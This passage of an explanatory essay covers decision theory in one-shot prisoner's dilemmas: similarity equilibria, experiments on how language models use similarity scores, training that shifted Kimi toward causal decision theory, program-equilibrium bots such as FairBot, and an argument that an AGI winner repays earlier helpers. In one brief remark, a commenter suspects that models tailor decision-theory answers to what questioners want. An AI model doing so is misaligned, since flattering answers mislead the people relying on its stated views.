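Hofstadter's superrational players need neither theory. They expect to choose alike, so they compare only the outcomes in which everyone makes the same choice and pick the best one. In his postal game, each of the twenty players would have earned 19 × $3 = $57 if everyone had cooperated and 19 × $1 = $19 if everyone had defected. With fourteen defectors and six cooperators, each defector was due 6 × $5 + 13 × $1 = $43 and each cooperator only 5 × $3 = $15. The cooperators wrongly assumed that they were in a group of superrational players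 and did worse than they would have by defecting, though the defectors would also have done better in such a group.

"We will all choose alike" is true even if everyone defects, so the argument needs more than that to show that anyone should cooperate. The player also has to choose as if she were choosing for everybody.

A CDT agent refuses to take this step, because defecting leaves her better off by 1 whatever her copy does. She can accept that her copy will do as she does, so she expects it to defect and expects to get 0. But she thinks if she had cooperated, she would have got −1, because her copy would still have defected.

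This view has some merit, because the two players are physically separate. If an electrical fault made one of them cooperate by accident, the other would still defect. A defender of FDT can accept this but deny that a decision is like a fault, since a conclusion that follows from the players' shared reasoning affects both of them. The two sides disagree about what the agent should hold fixed when she imagines choosing differently, and making the copy more exact would not settle that disagreement.

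### When the other player is only similar

Exact copies are rare even among computer programs. Two AI agents built on the same language model may differ in how the model is compressed, in the software around it or in their instructions. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats similarity as a matter of degree, using b for the probability that if you changed course, the other player would make the same change.

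Take a game that looks the same to both players, and suppose that both follow a strategy s. Let u(x, y) be the payoff to a player who follows x against someone who follows y. Then s is a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative strategy s′,

u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b·s′ + (1 − b)·s)

The left side is what a player gets if nobody changes. The right side is what she expects if she switches to s′ and the other player joins her with probability b, otherwise staying with s. When b is 0, she always switches alone, and the definition becomes Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy. When b is 1, the players always switch together, so they are in equilibrium only at the best outcome they can reach by acting alike, which is the outcome superrational players would choose.

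With the standard table, suppose that both players are cooperating and one considers defecting:

Keep cooperating: 1

Switch to defecting: b × 0 + (1 − b) × 2 = 2 − 2b

She has no reason to switch if 1 ≥ 2 − 2b, which means that b is at least one half. Now suppose that both are defecting and one considers cooperating:

Keep defecting: 0

Switch to cooperating: b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1

She has no reason to switch if b is at most one half. So the only equilibrium is for both to cooperate when b is above one half, and for both to defect when it is below. Switching only some of the time doesn't help, because with these payoffs the gain or loss is proportional to how often she switches.

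If cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the other player's by g, cooperation is stable when the similarity between the players, b, is at least c/g. For example, if g is ten times c, a similarity of 10% is enough.

The threshold of one half is consistent with the earlier result that an EDT agent cooperates only if the other player will match her choice more than 75% of the time. The other player can match her choice by chance, without following it. If the other player follows her with probability one half and otherwise tosses a fair coin, the coin will match her choice half the time, so they match in 75% of cases.

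This is also why a long record of agreement can mislead. Two players who defect against everyone agree every time, but it doesn't follow that either would cooperate if the other did. Similarly, the predictor who forecast two-boxing for everybody was nearly always right, but would make the same forecast for a one-boxer.

Kundu and colleagues construct a three-option game, similar to rock-paper-scissors, that has no equilibrium under this definition for any b strictly between 0 and 1. They offer the definition as a description of how language models behave, and then test it. They don't claim that a rational agent ought to reason this way, and a causal decision theorist who regards similarity as a mere correlation will defect however high b is.

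### Adding prediction and kindness

Similarity is only one possible reason to cooperate in a single encounter. The AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines two civilisations that meet once through a wormhole and never again. Each sends one player. A player who cooperates accepts a 1% chance of dying, and a player who defects gives the other a 2% chance of dying. Christiano adds up three quantities:

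| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K, kindness | How much the player values the other's survival, compared with her own |
| C, correlation | How much likelier the other is to cooperate if she does, because they decide in similar ways |
| R, reciprocity | How much likelier the other is to cooperate if she does, because the other predicts her choice and responds to it |

Cooperating raises the player's own risk by 1% and lowers the other player's by 2%, which she values as much as a K × 2% reduction in her own. Cooperating is also associated with a further (C + R) × 2% reduction in her own risk. She should therefore cooperate when K + C + R is more than one half. If K is 0.2, C is 0.1 and R is 0.25, she should cooperate, although none of the three would be enough alone.

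Without K and R, this is the threshold that Kundu and colleagues derive. But Christiano doubts that correlation alone is often enough to reach it. C is very hard to estimate, and it could be tiny because what a player already knows about how people behave in such games may account for most of the connection between her choice and a stranger's. Christiano thinks C is larger for an updateless agent, who sets that knowledge aside.

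Reciprocity can give players a reason to cooperate even if they have nothing in common, as long as one can predict the other and cooperates only with people who will cooperate in return. It is the only one of the three that applies to the payer in the opening story, since he doesn't care about the helper and nothing suggests that she thinks as he does. Christiano thinks people today are too bad at predicting one another for reciprocity to be much of a motive by itself.

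We cannot always separate the three. For example, someone may be kind because her ancestors did well by being kind to people like themselves. Her kindness then already contains a sort of prediction about the people she will meet.

Correlation (C) and kindness (K) can also reinforce each other. Suppose that the universe is so large that many pairs of strangers face this dilemma, and that the player cares a little about all of them. If she cooperates, this is evidence that slightly more of the others do too. If E is the average over all these players, she values the lives saved at 2% × E[C] × E[K] and the lives lost at 1% × E[C × K]. If she cares no more about players who resemble her than about others, E[C × K] equals E[C] × E[K], so she values the lives saved twice as much as the lives lost, however small C and K are. The argument is much weaker for a selfish player, because she cares only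 about people very like herself, so C and K are high for the same people. Christiano calls the analysis very rough.

### What language models do with a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues tested nine language models on the prisoner's dilemma, using the standard table with 1 added to every payoff. They told each model to maximise its own points and stated, as a percentage, how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own. They varied this figure from 0 to 100% in steps of ten and sampled each decision ten times. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time.

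| Model | As the similarity score rose from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Went from always defecting to always cooperating, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Made the same change over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also went from always defecting to always cooperating |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most, at 70%, when the score was 80%, and not at all above that |
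| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defected |
| GPT-4o | Mixed the two at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rose |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, a little above the theoretical threshold of 50%. When given more room to reason, Gemini 3 Flash switched to cooperating more sharply, at about 50%. The percentages are rough because each decision was sampled ten times, but the difference between never and always cooperating is clear enough.

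The models also responded to the payoffs much as the theory predicts. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no real difference. Raising the gift to 5 or 10 times its cost lowers the theoretical threshold to 20% or 10%, and with these larger gifts Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma came close to full cooperation once scores reached 10–30%.

The models' written reasoning suggests that kindness had little to do with this. Another language model sorted the reasoning into seventeen kinds of justification. The models often argued from their own payoff at every score, used superrational arguments more as the score rose, and rarely mentioned the players' total payoff. Qwen 3.5 27B, told that the other agent was 40% similar, assumed that it would copy Qwen's choice 40% of the time and otherwise defect. With the payoffs given, cooperating was then worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and defecting was worth 1, so Qwen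 defected. It noted that cooperating would have made sense only if the similarity were above 50%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes gave the causal argument instead. When told that the other agent was 100% similar, it reasoned that defection was the dominant choice, that the other agent would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. It used the symmetry to predict the outcome but never used it to choose an outcome. GPT-5.4 mini argued similarly.

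Other changes that should have made little difference to an ideal reasoner mattered a good deal. When the researchers described the same scores as percentages of difference, Claude Haiku always defected and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%. Cooperation also became rarer in a three-player game where each player could pay into a common pot, although the theoretical threshold was still one half. In that game, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku never cooperated.

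### Scores that measure nothing

The researchers then told five of the models where the score came from. Some scores supposedly measured how often the two agents agreed on moral dilemmas, personality questions or difficult exam questions. Others compared two sequences of coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had generated and assigned to the agents.

Matching coin tosses are not evidence about whether another agent would make the same choice as you in a prisoner's dilemma. Yet Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more as scores based on coin tosses rose, much as they did with other scores. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored the coin-toss scores, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Kundu and colleagues compare this to research in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

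The models' calculations in the first experiment looked like a sensible use of b, but Gemini and Claude Haiku made similar choices when the number they were given had nothing to do with b. Their cooperation is evidence that they respond to a high number labelled "similarity", but much weaker evidence that they can tell when another agent's choice depends on the same reasoning as theirs, which EDT and FDT require in different ways.

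A further experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers scored pairs of models on how often they gave the same answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The scores were low, and models that saw them defected almost every time, gaining less than 2% of what full cooperation would have added. The researchers then had the models judge one another's similarity by reading answers and explanations to the same exam. These scores were high, and when the same five models played with them, they gained about 62% of what full cooperation would have added. One of the five, GPT-5.4 mini, always defects, so some of the high scores encouraged other models to cooperate with a model that would exploit them.

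### What models say about the theories

Recent models mostly reject CDT when asked directly. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* tested seven leading models of early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in the lesion problem. FDT recommends this combination, but so does EDT if the agent already knows from her craving whether she has the lesion.

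The most systematic test is DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions developed from a dataset by Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and co-authors. According to the research group Epoch AI, a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, created the benchmark, and Oesterheld wrote most of its 537 questions. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test, for example, whether a model can work out what a given theory recommends. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, such as whether it would one-box.

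Oesterheld and co-authors found that models that do better on the capability questions tend to favour EDT on the attitude questions. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same trend in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. But EDT and FDT agree on nearly all of the attitude questions, so a model that gives the EDT answer could just as well favour FDT. In the Kimi research note, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 samples when asked for their favourite theory.

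It isn't clear how much these answers mean. One commenter on the note suspects that models tailor their answers to what the questioner probably wants, since most people who bring up a theory as obscure as FDT favor it.

### Training a model on twin dilemmas

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an attempt to change a model's views by having it play the prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's behaviour more likely the better it scores. They gave Kimi K2.6, a language model developed in China, 32 versions of the game to play against another run of itself. In one version, two market traders each decide whether to hold their prices or slash them. None of the prompts used words such as "cooperate" or "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the dilemma. Some versions raised the reward for defecting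 against a cooperator from 2 to 10.

At each training step, Kimi played each version sixteen times. The experimenters scored each run by its average payoff against the other runs in the group, then subtracted the group's average score. Training made above-average runs more likely and below-average runs less likely.

This procedure rewards defection. If a share p of a large group cooperates, a cooperating run scores p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1, while a defecting run scores 2p. The group's average is p.

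| Share that cooperates | Score of a cooperating run | Score of a defecting run | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A defecting run always scores 1 more than a cooperating run in the same group. Training compares runs while holding the behaviour of the rest of the group fixed, just as the CDT agent, in her dominance argument, compares acts while holding her copy's act fixed. As defection spreads, the group's average score falls towards 0, so the model eventually scores worse against itself than it did at the start.

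The trained model does better than the original against any fixed opponent, which is what this method improves, although some commenters took the result as a sign that the training was broken. Training would still push towards defection without subtracting the average, but more erratically. To favour cooperation, the experimenters would have had to reward something else, such as the two players' total payoff.

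It is therefore no surprise that Kimi learned to defect. The experimenters wanted to know whether it would also change its views about decision theory in general, and it did. Over 1,000 samples, it became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked for the correct decision theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. Only three of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while seven involved a predictor and three were abstract.

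The change depended on how the question was worded. Before training, Kimi never said that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational, and afterwards it said so in 18 out of 20 samples. But when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it said no every time, before and after training. In its reasoning, it seemed to persuade itself to agree with LessWrong that cooperation is rational.

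Some readers who favour FDT argued that even an FDT agent should defect in this training. If all the runs cooperate, or all defect, they all score the average and nothing is reinforced. On their view, the grading therefore doesn't reward joint cooperation, even though the game in the prompt does. If they are right, defection is a poor test of which theory a model follows, but this would not explain why Kimi began to endorse CDT in abstract discussion.

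The experimenters stress that they have shown only that the effect is possible, in a very simple setting designed to produce it with few resources. They think it very unlikely that companies will train their models on games so close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary training with several agents may push towards CDT much more weakly, and other training might easily reverse the effect. But companies may do far more multi-agent training than the 70 steps in this experiment. The experimenters have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

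So far, stronger models have moved away from CDT. In a comment on the experiment, a DTBench developer took this as evidence that AI companies are not yet doing much training that would push models toward CDT.

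## Cooperating with agents whose code can be read

A program that can read the other player's source code can try to work out what that player will do, whereas a language model that receives a similarity score has to trust that the score is accurate.

Suppose two people each write a program to play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program receives the other's source code and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect", so each is a policy that its opponent can inspect.

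The two simplest programs, CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects, ignore the other program's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither author could do better by changing only their own. Two DefectBots are in equilibrium, but two CooperateBots are not, because either author could switch to DefectBot and get 2 instead of 1.

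### A program that cooperates only with its copies

CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both authors submit it, they get 1 each. An author who submitted anything else would make the other's CliqueBot defect and would get at most 0, so it is an equilibrium for both to submit CliqueBot. Even a CDT agent could justify submitting CliqueBot, because her choice of program causally affects what the other program does.

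Two otherwise identical CliqueBots will both defect if one has a stray comment in its code. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that two economists came up with the idea for CliqueBot independently in the 1980s. J. V. Howard wrote his version in the programming language BASIC and Preston McAfee wrote his as a mathematical formula, so the two versions would have defected against each other. A programmer could give her program a list of other programs to accept, but she would have to think of them all in advance.

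### FairBot and Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that bases its choice on what its opponent does rather than on how the opponent is written. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. PA can be used to prove claims about programs because we can encode any program as a number and turn claims about what it does into claims about numbers.

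FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. If PA proves only truths, FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This case is harder to work out because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. All of them either expected both to defect or gave a bad argument for cooperation.

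The proof uses a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "PA contains a proof of P". Löb's theorem states:

If PA proves "□P → P", then PA proves P.

In words, if PA can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. Although PA's proofs are reliable, PA can't prove "□P → P" for every P. If P is "0 = 1", this would amount to PA proving its own consistency, and Kurt Gödel showed that it can't do that unless it is inconsistent.

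The theorem looks like circular reasoning, but the proof is sound:

1. Construct a sentence S that means "if PA proves S, then P". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose that PA proves S. PA can also verify that proof, so it proves "PA proves S". Together these give a proof of P. So □S → □P.
3. We assumed that □P → P. So □S → P.
4. But "□S → P" is just what S means, so we have now proved S.
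5. Since PA can carry out all of these steps itself, it proves S. By step 3, P follows.

To apply this to two FairBots, let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

| Step | What PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B, and □B → A | Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other will |
| 2 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of both claims yields a proof of each |
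| 3 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | Combine steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | A and B | Löb's theorem |

So there is a proof that both programs cooperate, and both cooperate because they find it. Neither has to go first or trust the other without proof. They can be written in different programming languages, and can even search for proofs in different logical systems if the systems have enough in common.

There is no matching proof that two FairBots both defect, because FairBot defects when it fails to find a proof, not when it finds one. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell reverse this with CupodBot, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot. The argument is the same as for FairBot with the two actions exchanged,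 because finding a proof makes CupodBot defect and FairBot cooperate.

They left open what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces CupodBot, and the same swap turns any proof about the two programs into another valid proof of the same length, so they must take opposite actions. Since no opponent can exploit FairBot, FairBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate.

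Critch regards FairBot as a challenge to CDT. When two FairBots in separate rooms are about to answer, a causal theorist could say, as they would of two copies, that each would do better to print "defect". But a program that did so would not be FairBot, and its opponent would have found no proof that it cooperates. Parfit's traveller is in much the same position once he reaches the city.

FairBot, however, just runs its code, so it never has to decide whether to go through with cooperating. Only the programmers make a choice, and they make it before anyone reads the code. A CDT agent and an FDT agent could both submit FairBot for ordinary reasons. The result therefore shows that cooperation in a single encounter can benefit agents whose policies are fixed and visible, but not that an agent who is free to reconsider should stick to her policy.

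### Why PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot

FairBot gets 1 from CooperateBot when it could have got 2. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- its opponent will cooperate with it
- its opponent would defect against DefectBot

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes both tests, as does PrudentBot itself. The argument from Löb's theorem works for two PrudentBots as it does for two FairBots.

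The second test needs a slightly stronger logical system. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot therefore runs the second test in PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent.

The table gives the payoffs, with the row program's first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
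|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **FairBot** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If a program is equally likely to meet each of the four, PrudentBot gets 1 on average, FairBot 0.75, DefectBot 0.5 and CooperateBot 0.

Barasz and colleagues jokingly defend defecting against a program that always cooperates, which may seem mean, by comparing the program to a common cold virus. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but it almost never does. You could describe this as cooperating with you, but nobody thinks you should repay the virus by infecting your friends.

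In the opening story, PrudentBot's second test corresponds to asking whether the woman would have given her savings to someone who never repays anybody. If she would have, a purely selfish payer who reasons like PrudentBot keeps the money.

A program can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot just by looking at how each treats it. Both provably cooperate with programs that resemble PrudentBot but cooperate more readily, and they differ only in how they treat other programs. Barasz and colleagues prove that any program of this general type that cooperates with FairBot, and considers only its opponent's behaviour towards itself, must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

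Prudence can lead to worse results. Duclaux and colleagues include a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. This program cooperates with FairBot, but it and PrudentBot defect against each other. No program does best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes whatever that program does.

### Programs with limited computing power

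No one could run FairBot as defined so far, because if there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, it has to search through infinitely many proofs before defecting. Critch's version searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates.

If k is very small, two of these programs find no proof and defect. When k is large enough, the proof that both programs cooperate is much shorter than k, so both find it and cooperate. The proof can be this short because it refers to the programs' long searches without going through them step by step. It has to include the number k, but writing k takes only about log k symbols, or 333 binary digits if k is 10¹⁰⁰. Critch shows that the programs cooperate for large k by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

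He extends the result to pairs of different programs. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and must search longer proofs when the other's code is longer. If their limits on proof length are high enough, they cooperate, even if one has a much higher limit than the other.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians published in September, reports that an AI model found a gap in Critch's published proof of this theorem ten years later. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was checking a list of open problems for Levine in July 2026, and it also suggested a repair. Critch corrected one of the theorem's assumptions. Researchers have since proved a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

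In November, Duclaux and colleagues went further and proved the theorem in Lean for a specific form of Peano arithmetic. The proof needs a fact that Critch had assumed: if a statement has a short proof, there is a reasonably short proof that it has one. Proving this took 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of code, most of which AI models wrote.

The theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate when k is above some threshold, but nobody knows what that threshold is, and Levine lists finding it as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues work out what their programs would do by proving theorems about them, because running the searches would be impractical.

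PrudentBot is harder to adapt. Barasz and colleagues expected versions with limited searches to reproduce all their results, given suitable settings. Duclaux and colleagues define a PrudentBot that uses the same limit k for both of its tests. It defects against CooperateBot and DefectBot, as it should, but they could not determine whether it cooperates with FairBot or with itself. To pass the second test, it must find a proof that its opponent's search of DefectBot's code fails. Whether a proof that a search of length k fails can fit within length k depends on an unsolved problem in logic. If it can't, PrudentBot defects against FairBot and its own copies.

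### Simulating the other program

A program could also find out what its opponent will do by running it. But if both programs do this, neither finishes, because each runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on.

Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program called ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs its opponent's program against itself and copies the result.

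Suppose that ε is 10% and that two of these programs, Ann's and Bob's, play each other. Ann's program draws a random number that requires it to simulate Bob's. The simulated copy of Bob's program also has to simulate, so it runs a copy of Ann's. This copy lands in the 10% case and cooperates at once. The copy of Bob's program therefore cooperates, and so does Ann's program. Bob's program runs its own chain of simulations, which may be longer or shorter but ends the same way.

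Every chain ends with a program that cooperates outright, and every program above it copies that choice, so both programs always cooperate. Ann's program runs (1 − ε)/ε = 9 simulations on average and has about a 0.5% chance of needing more than fifty.

Against DefectBot, Ann's program cooperates 10% of the time and gets −0.1 on average, so it is slightly exploitable. But exploiting it isn't worthwhile. If an opponent cooperates with probability p, Ann's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the opponent gets

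−p + 2 × (ε + (1 − ε)p) = 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p

When ε is 10%, an opponent that always defects gets 0.2 on average, and one that always cooperates gets 1. Always cooperating is the best response as long as ε is no more than one half. With a smaller ε, the program loses less to DefectBot but has to run more simulations. If ε is 1%, on average it loses only 0.01 but needs 99 simulations.

The limit on ε is another form of the similarity threshold from the previous section. Ann's program copies its opponent with probability 1 − ε, which must be at least c/g, where c is what a player loses by cooperating and g is what the other player gains. Here, though, the players need not be similar at all, because Ann's program runs its opponent's program and copies what it does.

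Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, see simulation as more practical than proof, because one can run a program as opaque as a large neural network even though it may be impossible to prove anything useful about it.

But this simple method fails with more than two players. In a three-player game, a program that simulates both of the others starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. If ε is 10%, each simulation starts an average of 1.8 more, so the process may never end. A program could pick one opponent at random to simulate, but if it saw that opponent defect, it couldn't tell whether the opponent was cheating or punishing the third player for cheating.

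Cooper and colleagues' programs set the number of levels of simulation at the start, and each simulated program gets fewer levels than the program simulating it. This works best if all the programs have access to the same random numbers, because they can then sustain any outcome in which each player does better than the worst the others could force on her. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve everything that comparing code can.

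### When the designs differ

Two programmers who both want their programs to cooperate may choose different methods. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) asks whether their programs would still cooperate with each other.

In most cases, programs that look for proofs and programs that simulate their opponents would cooperate with each other. Suppose FairBot plays ε-grounded FairBot, which either cooperates outright or simulates FairBot and copies its move. A proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, and ε-grounded FairBot would then cooperate too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

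PrudentBot requires proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot therefore requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If ε is 10%, the two programs cooperate as long as θ is at most 90%. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and ε-grounded FairBot then defects 90% of the time.

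With this change, FairBot, PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot all cooperate with one another and with a fourth program, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. Oesterheld mostly sets aside limits on proof length, so the doubts about PrudentBot with a limited search also apply here.

The machine-checked work covers a wider range of designs. The project that Levine's survey describes, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covered nine programs and proved the outcome of all 45 pairings, including each program against itself. The researchers wrote these proofs by hand, and an automated system then reproved 40 of the 45 outcomes without help. In November, Duclaux and colleagues extended this to twelve programs and settled 69 of 78 pairings. The outcomes of the other nine depend on the same kind of question about proof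 length as PrudentBot's.

Machine checking has also exposed a mistake. Critch, Dennis and Russell described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and said that it would cooperate with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues showed that it defects against everyone if its search limit is high enough. A proof that the program defects would also prove the quoted statement, because "I cooperate" would be false, so the program would defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The program looks reasonable, and even experts on the theorem misjudged it, so it would be unwise to judge how such a program behaves from a description of it.

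All of these results are about a game with one obvious way to cooperate, but many bargains have several. A helper might want half of the payer's fortune when the payer is willing to give only a tenth, though both would prefer either arrangement to no deal. Barasz and colleagues say that programs like FairBot can turn such a game into a bargaining problem, but they offer no way to solve it.

### What the programs must be able to see

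Barasz and colleagues call their set-up artificial, mainly because the programs exchange code with perfect reliability. LaVictoire and colleagues add that even AI agents would rarely be able to read each other's code. People would find this even harder, and may be unable to read a powerful agent well enough to use any of these methods.

Duclaux and colleagues studied how fully programs need to be able to read each other to cooperate. They simulated populations of eight programs, including FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, in which programs with above-average scores became more common. When the programs could read each other fully, all 1,000 populations ended up cooperating completely, even though two DefectBots were still in equilibrium. FairBot survived in every population.

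They then gave each program only an imperfect signal of which program it was facing. A program cooperated if the probability that its opponent was one it would normally cooperate with met a set threshold. With a threshold of 80% and a signal that depended on how programs behave, removing 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent led to universal defection, but at 48% every population cooperated. With a threshold of 50%, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough for cooperation, while a threshold of 100% required a signal that removed all of it. These figures apply only to eight very simple programs, but they suggest that cooperation may not require perfect transparency and that it can disappear suddenly as transparency declines.

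The kind of information a signal reveals matters, as well as the amount. Suppose each player can always replace her program with one that looks the same to her opponent but acts differently. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, if neither player randomises over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both players defect, however much else they can see of each other's programs.

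This is a problem for the payer in the opening story. Reading his mind perfectly while he was poor would do the helper little good if he could change it unnoticed once he was rich. She would have to find something in it that would stop him from changing it.

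## The argument that a winner should repay earlier helpers

The opening story resembles the situation of some people who worry about advanced AI. They accept lower salaries or give away savings to make it more likely that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, turns out well. If it does, whoever controls it may become richer and more powerful than anyone in history. Nobody has signed a contract to share the proceeds with those who helped.

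Tamsin Leake, who co-founded the AI research group Orthogonal, thinks that a winner who follows a logical decision theory (LDT) would share the gains with earlier helpers anyway. She made the argument in comments on Eden and Mowshowitz's *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI*, a conversation about which investments would do well as AGI approaches. In her view, money will hardly matter after AGI arrives, because either everyone will die or people will live in a utopia where old fortunes count for little. She thought that helping to slow AI progress was probably a better use of money than investing. She argued that whoever makes a powerful AI safe will have succeeded because there was time for the extra work that safety requires, and will owe part of that success to the people who helped slow AI progress.

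Leake calls the reward a share of a "handshake", in which agents who want different things agree to pursue one combined goal that gives each of them some of what they want. A helper's share would be the weight the winner gives to the helper's wishes when deciding how to use its resources.

Another commenter doubted that money would stop mattering. The commenter argued that resources will be limited even in an age of plenty, and that once machines do all the work, people without wealth or wealthy friends will have no way to earn money. The commenter added that somebody will have to decide what the AI is for, and that the rich have usually had more say in such decisions. Leake replied that the people who build the AI will choose its goal and are unlikely to tell it to divide control according to present wealth. The argument for repayment doesn't depend on who is right, because a winner could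 give earlier helpers either money or influence.

### The steps of the argument

Leake gives the argument in a few sentences and leaves some of its premises unstated. In full, it goes like this:

1. Some people can help an agent, at a cost to themselves, long before anyone knows whether it will win.
2. They are more willing to help an agent that would repay them, and to some extent they can tell which agents would.
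3. Agents that would repay therefore get more help than similar agents that would not, and they win more often.
4. Winning more often is worth more to such an agent than what it pays out when it wins.
5. An adopter, meaning an agent that decides by LDT, follows the policy that is best overall, even after it has already had the benefit.
6. An adopter that wins will therefore repay the people who helped it, including people whose help it could not observe at the time.

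Leake states that agents who repay do well more often because they repay. She does not explain how helpers can tell who will repay them, or how much a winner can spare.

The conclusion covers help the winner didn't observe, because a helper acts on her prediction of what the winner will do, and that prediction can be right even if the winner doesn't know about her. Suppose a woman spends a year persuading a government to delay a dangerous project, and a research team that has never heard of her uses the extra year to fix a flaw in its own AI. If the team would later investigate who had helped it and pay them, and she helped because she correctly predicted this, then the team got the year partly because of its policy of repaying helpers. The team doesn't need to know what she did until it pays her.

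The argument for repayment does not require the winner to be grateful. On her own page, Leake warns that some people learn how LDT agents cooperate and conclude that this is what altruism really is. She thinks they are usually wrong about their own values. An LDT agent cooperates with others in proportion to their power, and only when this serves its goals, whereas Leake wants fairness for its own sake. The argument therefore gives the winner no reason to repay a child, or anyone else who could not have affected who won. It also covers only rewards for helping, and threats against people who don't help raise separate problems.

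### How closely this resembles Parfit's hitchhiker

Leake defends her argument by comparing it to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which the traveller gets his lift only if the driver foresees that he will pay for it.

| | Parfit's hitchhiker | Repaying people who helped AI go well |
|---|---|---|
| **Payer** | The stranded traveller | Whoever ends up controlling advanced AI, or the AI itself |
| **Helper** | The driver | Anyone who made that outcome likelier |
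| **Help** | A lift to the city | Money, research or extra time |
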